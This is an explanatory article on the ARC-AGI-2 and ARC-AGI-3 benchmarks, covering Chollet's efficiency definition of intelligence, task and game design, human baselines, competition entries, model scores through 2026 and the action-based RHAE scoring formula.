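# ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3: how the tests work and how AI models have scored

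## Chollet's definition of intelligence and the launch of ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 test how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system handles problems it has not seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes as ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the non-profit in April 2024. "ARC" stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, Chollet's original collection of puzzles, and "AGI" for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system about as versatile as a person. Unlike many AI tests, which call for expert knowledge, the ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles and games that ordinary people can work out without special training. Leading models scored close to zero on each test at its release and had come close to full marks by late 2026.

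### Intelligence as efficiency

The tests rest on a definition of intelligence from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks such as board games. People need general ability to learn to play chess well, so their skill is good evidence of intelligence. A chess program's skill is not, because its developers can supply it by writing in knowledge of the game (Chollet calls built-in knowledge "priors") or by training the program on more and more games. Enough of either can produce any level of skill without showing how the system would handle a game it had never encountered.

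Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how little prior knowledge and experience a system needs to become good at new tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. In the formal version, a system's result on each task is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

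and its intelligence is the weighted average over a chosen range of tasks. Everything here except skill is an amount of information, which Chollet measures by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Take the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the fraction of it that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience adds up, over each step of practice, how much more of the program an ideal learner could have got from the new data. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction still missing for someone who has both the starting system and the simplest solution to the practice examples. A system that starts out with the answer gets a result near zero, because nothing is missing.

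No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody can compute the formula for a real AI system. Chollet used it to guide the design of tests. In his view, a fair test uses tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, gives every solver the same small amount of experience, and lists the prior knowledge it assumes. For that knowledge he chose the core knowledge priors, basic notions that developmental psychologists think people are born with: objects that persist and affect each other by contact, agents with goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. He excluded language and learned symbols such as arrows.

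Chollet offered this definition as a useful one, not as the one true definition. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. Someone who shares that doubt can still accept the tests as evidence about one important ability.

### ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 result

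Chollet published the first puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each task has a few example pairs of coloured input and output grids, and a test grid for which the solver must produce the output. A small example in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* uses grids of two cells by two. In the first pair, the top-left cell of the input is, say, blue and the other three are black; in the output all four are blue. In the next two pairs, the coloured cell is at the bottom left, yellow in one and pink in the other, and its colour again fills the output. The test grid has one green cell at the bottom right, so the answer is four green cells. A program that had only memorised the examples could not solve the test, because none of them includes green or has a single coloured cell in that corner. Real tasks use up to ten colours on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and the solver has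 to choose the size of the output and get every cell right.

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). o3 is a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. By then, a combination of competition programs that used little computing could score 81% on another hidden set, so the test had little room left to distinguish between strong systems.

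The Foundation's staff had older reasons for wanting a successor, which they had been developing since late 2021. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks, but that all the entries together solved 49%. Most of the successful entries used brute-force search, trying large numbers of combinations of simple grid operations until one reproduced the examples. This meant that computing power alone might solve nearly half the test. Competitors had also received an estimated 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks over four years, and each score revealed a little about the tasks.

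### The design of ARC-AGI-2

The Foundation launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. The benchmark kept the original format and core knowledge priors, but its evaluation sets exclude every task that the 2020 entries had solved. According to ARC Prize (2025), the new tasks target three abilities because reasoning models were weak in them.

Symbolic interpretation means treating a shape as standing for something else. In one task, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and a shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. Models that attempted such tasks checked for symmetry and mirroring and identified which elements connected, but did not treat the symbols as having a meaning.

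Other tasks combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went, so the solver practically can't place the fifth without first placing the other four. Models could reliably find and apply the rules when a task had only one or very few.

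The remaining ability is applying a rule according to context. In the Foundation's example, the solver pulls shapes out of the grid and stacks them on the left or right side, depending on a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline. A model might well work out the stacking but miss the condition that determines the side.

People also take longer on these tasks. Chollet and colleagues reported an average of 2.7 minutes per completed task, whereas people had solved many ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost instantly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the next test, reports a wider gap, with times of about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2.

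Developers may train their systems on 1,000 public tasks, which range from very easy to very hard and include some from ARC-AGI-1. Scores come from three separate evaluation sets of 120 tasks each:

- Anyone can see the public set and use it to try out a system.
- The semi-private set is hidden, but the Foundation uses it to test commercial models, and so has to send the tasks to the companies' servers through an API, the interface by which outside software calls a model. ARC Prize requires the companies to retain none of the data and acknowledges that some may leak over time.
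- The private set is for the yearly competition, in which programs run without internet access.

The Foundation calibrated the three sets by dividing the tasks so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between them. A system that scores much higher on the public set than on a hidden one has therefore probably benefited from the public tasks being available.

Solvers get two attempts at each test grid and must get all of a task's test grids right, though most tasks have only one test grid. They get a second attempt because some tasks are ambiguous by design and the task writers may have overlooked ambiguities in others.

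### What the human scores mean

To check that people could do the tasks, the Foundation recruited 407 members of the public and tested them between November 2024 and May 2025, mostly in San Diego. Each person worked alone at a computer for 90 minutes on candidate tasks in random order. About nine or ten people tried each task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a summary of the study. Occupation, mathematical background and experience with puzzles were not clearly related to how well participants did.

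A candidate task got into the evaluation sets only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. The human score of "100%" means only that every task in the sets passed this selection, and no participant is known to have solved all 120 tasks in a set. The 98% that the Foundation lists for people on ARC-AGI-1 is instead one person's score, according to the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. That person attempted all 100 private tasks and solved 98. The two-person rule was also looser at first for tasks with several test grids. Chollet and colleagues let such a task through the initial screening if two people had each solved at least one grid, although they add that each task in the evaluation sets was later completed by two testers.

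The average participant scored well below 100%. The launch post gives 60%, while the paper's figures vary with the counting method. Participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted when rejected candidate tasks are included, 66% in the final selection, and 75% when each task has equal weight. These figures may include the easier training tasks. The LessWrong post estimates from a chart in the paper that an average of 4.8 people solved each semi-private task, which comes to 53% or less. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* code repository gives 66% for the public evaluation set, which is supposed to be equally hard. The discrepancy is unexplained, so "about 60%" is best read as a rough figure.

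The selection rule could let in very hard tasks by luck. If nine people try a task and each has a one-in-nine chance of solving it, two or more will succeed about a quarter of the time. Some tasks in the "100%" test may therefore be beyond most people. But the average probably understates what the participants could have done with more patience. The researchers counted any look at a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, and participants earned $5 for each task they solved within a fixed time, so they had a good reason to skip the hard ones.

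The launch post also gives a human cost of $17 per task, based on an attendance fee of $115 to $150 and the $5 reward. It does not show the full calculation, but the figure can be roughly reconstructed from the study's totals. In 515 sessions, participants solved 8,277 test grids, or some 6,350 tasks at about 1.3 test grids per task. The attendance fees come to between $59,000 and $77,000, or $9 to $12 per solved task, and the reward brings this to between $14 and $17. Attendance fees therefore made up most of the cost. The Foundation thinks the true limit is more like $2 to $5 per task.

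The launch table also oddly lists $17 beside 100%. The $17 is the cost of one solution from one person, but reaching 100% took nine or ten people per task, which by the same rough totals cost between $60 and $80 per task.

### Launch scores and the argument about cost

ARC Prize published these starting scores, with the ARC-AGI-2 results for AI systems on the semi-private set:

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
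|---|---|---|---|
| People (at least two per task) | 98% | 100% | $17 |
| People (average) | 64.2% | 60% | $17 |
| o3-preview, low computing | 75.7% | 4% (estimate) | $200 |
| o1-pro | about 50% | 1% (estimate) | $200 (estimate) |
| ARChitects, winner of the 2024 competition | 53.5% | 3% | $0.25 |
| o3-mini-high | 35% | 0.0% | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.3% | 0.0% | $0.29 |

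Pure language models such as GPT-4.5, which lack the extended reasoning of the o-series, scored about 0%. The differences among the AI systems mean little, since Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise. The o3-preview figure is an extrapolation from ARC-AGI-1 tasks that carried over into the new test. For the high-compute version, the Foundation guessed 15 to 20%, at thousands of dollars per task. It could not check either guess on the public release, because OpenAI released a different model as o3 in April 2025. That model scored at most 2.9%, at $2.52 per task, in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

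With ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation began reporting cost beside every score. It argued that a program with unlimited time and money could pass the test without intelligence, by searching through possible solutions until it found the right one. "Intelligence is about finding the solution efficiently, not exhaustively," it wrote in the launch post. The Foundation chose dollars because they allow the most direct comparison between people and machines. The o3 preview's score alone would not have shown how much computing it used. It generated 1,024 samples per task in the expensive setting and six in the cheap one, and the extra computing raised its score by 12 points.

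But dollar costs also depend on things unrelated to the solver. The cheap o3 run on the 100 hidden tasks used 33.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The launch post listed its cost as $200 per task. The Foundation's results page now lists $26 for the same model and answers, because the Foundation has switched from one OpenAI price list to another. For the run on 400 public tasks, Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a cost of $6,677, while the Foundation's table now lists $66,772. The human figure is no firmer, since it reflects how much people in San Diego must be paid to take part for 90 minutes.

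Even if prices were stable, a deeper problem would remain, because Chollet's formula has no term for money or computing. Its denominator contains priors and experience, both measured as information. In 2019 Chollet mentioned efficiency in computing, time and energy as possible additions to the definition. Cost per task covers the computing a system uses to answer but not its training, which gives it priors and experience. The Foundation's rules for outside submissions set no limit on spending for pre-training. A company could therefore train a model on millions of imitation puzzles so that it solves each new task for pennies. That practice would lower the model's score under Chollet's formula but would not appear in its cost per task, so the model would look efficient.

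Cost per task therefore fails as a measure of skill-acquisition efficiency. It works better as a check on brute force, because price changes usually matter little next to thousandfold differences in cost. The Foundation called cost only an "initial proxy" when it reported the o3 result. Cost doesn't control for priors or experience, so the test relies on hidden tasks with a few examples each to do that. The check on brute force also weakens as computing gets cheaper. By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, about an eighth of the human cost. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation switched to counting a solver's actions, which are closer to what Chollet means by experience.

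## ARC-AGI-2 results from 2025 to 2026: competition entries and frontier models

### ARC Prize 2025

The Foundation first used ARC-AGI-2 as a competition in ARC Prize 2025, which ran from 26 March to 3 November 2025 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Kaggle ran each submitted program without internet access on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors. The program had at most 12 hours to work through 240 hidden tasks, which made up the semi-private and private sets. The Foundation reported that the winner's program cost $0.20 per task, or just under $50 for a full run. Because entries could not call commercial models online, competitors used models small enough to fit on this hardware. The grand prize required a score of 85% on the private set.

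*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. The winning team, NVARC, scored only 24.03%, followed by the ARChitects with 16.53%, MindsAI with 12.64% and the fourth-place team with 6.67%. NVARC's score was still well above the 3% that the 2024 winning program had scored on ARC-AGI-2. The ARChitects wrote that earlier program, which used a language model to produce the answer grid piece by piece. They had since replaced the language model with a diffusion model, which starts from a blanked-out grid and fills it in over several passes.

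### How NVARC combined synthetic puzzles with test-time training

Test-time training means training a model further on the examples of the very task it has to solve, just before it answers. The ARChitects had won with it in 2024. NVARC kept most of their design and added a far larger supply of practice puzzles. NVIDIA and Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe the main steps:

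1. The team broke puzzles down into concepts and had open language models, progressively stronger ones, generate new puzzles in stages.
2. It trained a version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3 on 3.26 million samples, which included altered copies of the same puzzles. The model has at most 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It learned to write out the answer grid directly, without reasoning in words first.
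3. For each hidden task, the program trained the model again on that task's example pairs. To save memory and time, it adjusted only a small set of added parameters.
4. The model then proposed several answer grids. The program showed it the puzzle rotated and mirrored, and ranked the grids by how probable the model rated each one across these views.

A task has only a few example pairs, so programs that use test-time training have to generate more from them. They commonly hold out one pair, train the model to predict its output from the others, and repeat this with rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies. In the two-by-two puzzle where a single coloured cell fills the whole grid, the test has a green cell at the bottom right, and none of the examples does. Turning the first example upside down and changing blue to green produces that case, so the model can practise on something very close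 to the test without seeing the answer.

NVARC's final entry also included components based on a much smaller network, the Tiny Recursive Model.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the competition's first prize for a paper on this model, which has 7 million parameters compared with NVARC's 4 billion. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it from scratch on ARC puzzles, without any general text.

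The network works with the puzzle, its current answer, and a set of numbers that serves as scratch memory. It updates the scratch memory several times using the puzzle and the current answer, then uses the scratch memory to revise the answer. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times. The network can therefore correct a wrong cell in the next cycle, whereas an ordinary language model can't change a cell it has already written in its answer grid. The network needs so few parameters because it reuses the same ones in every cycle.

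The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and no training before the test. For each puzzle, a new network starts from random values and searches for the shortest description of the examples. On ARC-AGI-1, it solved at least 20% of the puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on one consumer graphics card. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 4%, which the Foundation treats as noise. CompressARC fits Chollet's definition most closely because its developers supplied a design but no practice, and its ARC-AGI-2 score suggests how hard the newer tasks are without practice.

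### Refinement loops around commercial models

In early 2025, commercial models scored no better than the competition entries. OpenAI's o3 scored at most 2.9% in April. By the end of the year, IntuitionLabs listed scores of 17.6% for GPT-5.1 and 52.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, both reported by OpenAI.

Outside developers raised these models' scores with refinement loops, which repeatedly propose a solution to a task, check it against feedback and improve it. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes one such program, built on xAI's Grok 4. The model writes plain-English instructions for solving the task, and other copies of Grok 4 follow them on the example pairs. The program scores each set of instructions by the accuracy of the resulting grids, then uses the scores to evolve the instructions further. It reached 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, when the previous best was 25%.

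ARC tasks suit such loops because the examples come with answers, so a program can reject any rule that doesn't reproduce those answers. But a rule can reproduce them all and still be wrong. In the two-by-two puzzle, the coloured cell is in the left column in all three examples. The rule "fill the grid with the colour in the left column" works for all three but fails on the test, where the green cell is on the right.

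The loops were also expensive. ARC Prize (2025) verified a loop by the startup Poetiq that raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to about $31. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task.

Reasoning models do some of this checking on their own. In one trace that Chollet and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected an arrangement that broke a requirement of the puzzle, then tried others. The extra checking can be wasteful. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while its slower variant, Gemini 3 Deep Think, used 138,000. The Foundation expected companies to build refinement into their own products over time. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% at $15.72 per task, matching Poetiq's score at half the cost and without an external refinement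 loop.

The most accurate loop, described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), scored 72.9% in February 2026 at $38.99 per task. Its score was well above the average person's result of about 60%, but its cost was more than twice the $17 per task that the Foundation gives for humans.

### Near-perfect scores in 2026

Four months later, a commercial model had scored 16 points higher. The table shows the main steps. Its 2026 model scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not list costs.

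| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | up to 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% | about $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | "Modality-driven search" solver | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – |
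| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

The semi-private set has 120 tasks, so the difference between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 is about four tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (93.8%) and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (94.2%) scored between them. The test is no longer much help in determining which of these four models is best, but it still distinguishes between weaker ones. Among models the Foundation tested in October and November 2026, Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 23.5%, Meta's Muse Spark Open 57.5% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small 81.7%.

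Prices fell quickly among lower-scoring models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that the Foundation tested in August 2026, scored 42.4% at $0.45 per task. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored somewhat less at the end of 2025, at five times the price.

### Training on similar tasks

Chollet and colleagues think that part of the rise up to the end of 2025 came from models' familiarity with this kind of puzzle. A hidden test set exposes ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones, but it doesn't expose the problem that worries the Foundation. Reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat different from what they have learned if they know the general area well. A model that has trained on a great deal of public material may therefore do well on hidden tasks that closely resemble the public ones, without being able to handle tasks that are much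 more different.

A developer can produce this familiarity in bulk because software can check ARC answers exactly. A program or language model generates new puzzles with known solutions, a reasoning model tries to solve them, and software compares its answers with the correct grids. The developer discards the failures and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The improved model can then attempt harder puzzles, and the process repeats without anyone having to write a puzzle or explain a solution.

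Nguyen and Trinh carried out part of this cycle publicly, training Qwen3.8-27B on 1,036 of its own reasoning traces, all of which ended in the correct grid. Whether the large companies did the same on a bigger scale is unknown. The Foundation says it can't tell whether the overfitting it suspects is accidental or intentional, or how much it helps.

Its main evidence comes from testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Foundation gives models each grid as rows of digits, with instructions that mention neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The public ARC website and software use those colours for 3 and 6. Nothing in the digits suggests them, so the model must have recognised the format and recalled the colour code from its training.

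This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC material, but it doesn't show that the model had practised on it. The colour code appears wherever people discuss ARC puzzles or publish programs for solving them, so a model trained on a large part of the web would probably pick it up. Knowing that 3 is green is also little help in finding a puzzle's rule, so having read about ARC wouldn't seriously undermine the score, whereas having practised on many imitation puzzles would.

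The hidden tasks rule out the simplest kind of cheating, recalling published answers. The solver from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* shows little sign of this on the public tasks. In a cheaper configuration, it scored 76.1% on them, only about three points more than on the semi-private ones.

But the hidden sets do little to guard against practice on similar tasks, because the public training tasks have the same format and draw on the same core knowledge priors. If a model scored 95% after a lot of practice, the score would still show real skill at solving unseen ARC puzzles, but it would be much weaker evidence of how efficiently the model acquired that skill.

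Nguyen and Trinh measured how much such practice helps small models. They started with NVARC's released model, which averaged 28.96% on the semi-private set, and trained it further on 1,920 real public tasks. The average rose to 31.72%. They also built 95,993 synthetic tasks, checking that every rule behaved differently from the others and that simple shortcuts couldn't solve any task. Training on these brought no improvement over the real tasks alone. NVARC's model had already seen millions of synthetic samples, so it may have had little left to gain. The new tasks also resembled the real ones less than they could have, since the output grid had the same dimensions as the input in 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. Whatever the reason, the result counts against the idea that training on any large set of grid puzzles will raise the score.

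More reasoning time made a larger difference. Qwen3.8-27B scored 22.8% when the Foundation set it to low reasoning effort and 42.4% at a very high setting, with no change in training. Poetiq's loop likewise added 23 points to a model's score without retraining it. Practice on similar tasks can't explain these gains by itself, although it may be what makes longer reasoning productive. Chollet and colleagues similarly argue that refinement loops still depend on the underlying model's knowledge of the domain.

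GPT-5.6's scores in July 2026 also fit the Foundation's suspicion. The model scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games were new and looked quite different. A model that could handle new problems in general might have been expected to do better. But the games also require exploration and memory, which grid puzzles hardly test, so the low score could instead reflect weakness in those skills. To settle the question, a company would have to train two identical models, except that one would see no grid puzzles, and compare their scores.

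### ARC Prize 2026

The Foundation ran the ARC-AGI-2 competition for the last time in 2026. Under the rules on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, the target remained 85%, prizes totaled $700,000, and the grand prize would go to the top score even if nobody reached the target.

Four teams did. The Foundation announced the results on 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private set, and Tufa Labs came second. Chen received about $450,000 in score and paper prizes, and the four teams shared a $150,000 bonus. A year earlier, the winning entry had been almost 14 points behind the best commercial model without an outside loop. Chen's was less than five points behind GPT-6.2, although the two scores come from different hidden sets.

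Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how Chen's program works. All the winning programs are open source and run offline. Nguyen and Trinh describe in detail a less successful approach under the same limits. Their account shows the problems that any entrant using a reasoning model had to overcome.

The main constraint was time. On the contest computer, Qwen3.8-27B produces about 490 tokens per second, or some 21 million in 12 hours. The 240 tasks have about 340 test grids, which leaves around 62,000 tokens per grid, enough for one long attempt but not two. Nguyen and Trinh therefore gave every grid a long first attempt before starting any second one, and cut off the reasoning at a fixed length. After each answer, the model also wrote a short Python program for the rule. If the program reproduced the examples, its output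 could serve as the second attempt with little extra computation. The score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, about what the Foundation had measured for the original model without a time limit. Most of the gain came from these changes to how the model ran, not from the extra training on its own reasoning.

They then turned to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion parameters that uses only 6 billion for each token. It is fast for its size, but it takes up so much memory that the computer could work on only a few puzzles at once. Each layer contains 512 "experts", sub-networks that specialise in different inputs. Nguyen and Trinh kept 296 per layer, chosen partly from records of which experts were active on public ARC tasks. Removing the rest and storing the model more compactly freed enough memory for 3.6 times as much working text. With a tool that let it check its programs, the model scored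 56.67% on the semi-private set, more than twice the previous year's winning score but far below Chen's.

Much cheaper methods also improved. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a solver with no neural network that searches for the shortest program that accounts for the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks at $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger had to write in detectors for core-knowledge patterns, so in Chollet's terms they supplied the priors by hand. Combined with NVARC's model, the solver scored 31.53% on Kaggle. Luck could account for much of the apparent gain over NVARC alone, because Nguyen and Trinh found that scores from identical runs of the NVARC model vary with a standard deviation of about two points. Faisal also mentions a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that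 reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than four times the Tiny Recursive Model's score.

Chen's result also bears on the dispute about training. The program solved more than 90% of the private tasks, which, unlike the semi-private ones, have never passed through an AI company's servers, so leaks are not needed to explain scores this high. The program may still have been trained on similar puzzles, because the contest limits what a program may use during its 12-hour run, not how its developer trained it beforehand.

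## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions, scored by number of actions

In an ARC-AGI-2 task, the solver can see every example from the start and knows that it has to complete the test grid. Outside a test, people often have to figure out for themselves how something works and what is worth doing. The Foundation therefore built ARC-AGI-3 from small video games, which it calls environments, and doesn't tell the player the rules or the goal. Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, argues in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that static tests miss part of intelligence because "reality is interactive".

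The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists four abilities that such games require of an agent, a system that acts on its surroundings. The agent has to explore, because it learns about the game only by acting. It has to build a model of the game that predicts what each action will do. It has to decide what to aim for. Finally, it has to plan a series of moves and change course when something unexpected happens. The grid puzzles mainly tested modelling.

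Games also record everything the solver tried. The Foundation scores players by how many actions they need to finish a game they have never seen. An action is a move in the game, such as a key press or a click, and a model has unlimited time to think between moves. A program that tries things at random usually needs far more actions than one that quickly works out the rules.

The argument for counting actions is that it fits Chollet's definition of intelligence better than measuring cost in dollars. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* points out that cost reflects how much computing a system uses, whereas the number of actions reflects how much experience of the game it needed. But Chollet measured experience by the information an ideal learner could get from it, while an action counts the same whether it reveals a rule or nothing. Players also use actions to carry out a plan.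 Suppose a level takes at least 20 actions, and a person finishes it in 25 and a model in 30. The model used only a fifth more actions overall, but twice as many beyond the minimum.

Like cost per task, the count leaves out whatever a model learned in training.

### The preview of 2025

The Foundation tested the format in July 2025 with three public games and a 30-day competition judged on three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen and favoured those. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), it completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions and scored 12.58%. The Foundation's charts of human play stop at 600 actions per game, though some people needed more.

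The designers concluded that some games were too easy to beat by random search and that counting actions distinguished searching from understanding. They added an undo button at players' request and made it clearer which controls work in each game. Some programs had repeated moves for so long that the recordings reached tens of gigabytes, so the designers planned to limit the length of a run.

### How a game looks to a new player

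The public game ls20 has seven levels. Its name is a code because a descriptive title might give away what the player has to do. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and knows which controls are available. Both people and models are otherwise told only that they are playing a game and should try to win.

Each game uses some of seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell of the grid. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. After each action the player sees the new state of the grid, sometimes preceded by a short animation.

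In ls20, the player moves around a map. The goal, which is harder to discover, is to transform a symbol so that it matches another object and then bring it to that object. The first level gives the player three lives. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that the player can restart the current level at any time, but that the restart counts as an action.

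The first level of every game is a tutorial meant to be easy. In ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries. Later levels require players to combine what they have learned, often with something new. Another public game, tu93, is a maze where the player must also deal with guards and moving patrols.

### Design rules and hidden games

The Foundation hired eleven game developers, who started each game by writing a half-page description for their colleagues to criticise. The games may rely only on the core knowledge priors, so they can't use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures of things like keys, or conventions such as green for "go". Every game also needs several mechanics, so that a developer can't make it harder just by enlarging the map.

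The developers had to make each game different from existing video games and from the rest of the collection. To check this, the Foundation asked whether one program could solve two of its games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This test is lenient, because two games could share most of their logic and still pass. If each game needs a 100-line program, the pair fails only when 100 lines or fewer can solve both, which means the second game needs almost no extra code. The novelty of the collection therefore depends more on the developers' judgement than on this check.

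The rule against lucky wins is stricter. Random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Software tested this by playing up to a million random steps and by estimating the chance of winning from a map of the states a player can reach. The paper allows occasional lucky wins on tutorial levels, which explains the figure of 1 in 355 for ls20.

The finished collection has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in them, with six to ten per game. Another 55 games are semi-private and 55 are private, and these two sets are used the same way as in ARC-AGI-2.

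The Foundation suspects that practice on similar tasks raised ARC-AGI-2 scores, so it made the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games harder than the public ones and unlike them. Lukas Donkers, the first developer it hired, told Push to Talk that training on the public games probably wouldn't help with the hidden ones. The drawback is that a much higher score on the public set no longer suggests that a system has benefited from seeing the problems, as it did with ARC-AGI-2, because the public games are now easier.

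### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, pronounced "ray". It compares the agent's number of actions on each level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A level it doesn't complete counts as zero. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because early levels are easier and more open to luck. Here is an example for a game with five levels, of which the agent completes four:

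| Level and weight | *h* ÷ *a* | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 15 | | | 5.5 |

The game score is 5.5 ÷ 15, or 36.7%. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%. The cap doesn't affect this example, but if the agent had earned the maximum of 1.15 on all four levels, the cap would reduce its average from 76.7% to 66.7%. *Witness* (2026), which uses the same score for another set of puzzles, points out that efficient play on one level can therefore make up for inefficient play on another, but never for an unsolved level. The overall result is the average score across all games.

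The maximum score for a level is 115%, which an agent reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. The formula printed in the April 2026 version of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper would allow 132%, because it limits *h* ÷ *a* to 1.15 and then squares it. However, the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115%, and *VISTA* (2026), which reports results from the official scoring software, gives a formula that applies the limit after squaring. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also describes games as having five levels, although its design rules require at least six.

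### The cut-off and the objections to squaring and capping

Testing a leading model on the full evaluation set can cost tens of thousands of dollars. To limit the cost, the Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. An agent that finished at that point would get only 4% for the level, so the Foundation considers the effect on scores negligible.

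This reasoning leaves out the later levels, which an agent can reach only by completing the earlier ones. Suppose an agent needs six times as many actions as the human baseline on level 1 of a five-level game, then matches the baseline on the other four levels. It would score 93.5% without the cut-off and zero with it. Such agents may be rare, but the squared formula doesn't make their loss from the cut-off small.

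The Foundation squares the ratio to separate near-human play more clearly from wasteful play. It thinks half marks would be too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. The score is modelled on a robot navigation measure that compares the shortest route with the one the robot took, but that measure doesn't square the ratio. Chollet's definition doesn't call for squaring either, since experience appears in its denominator without an exponent. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) later offered what it describes as the first formal account of the squared penalty, based on a trade-off between speed and depth.

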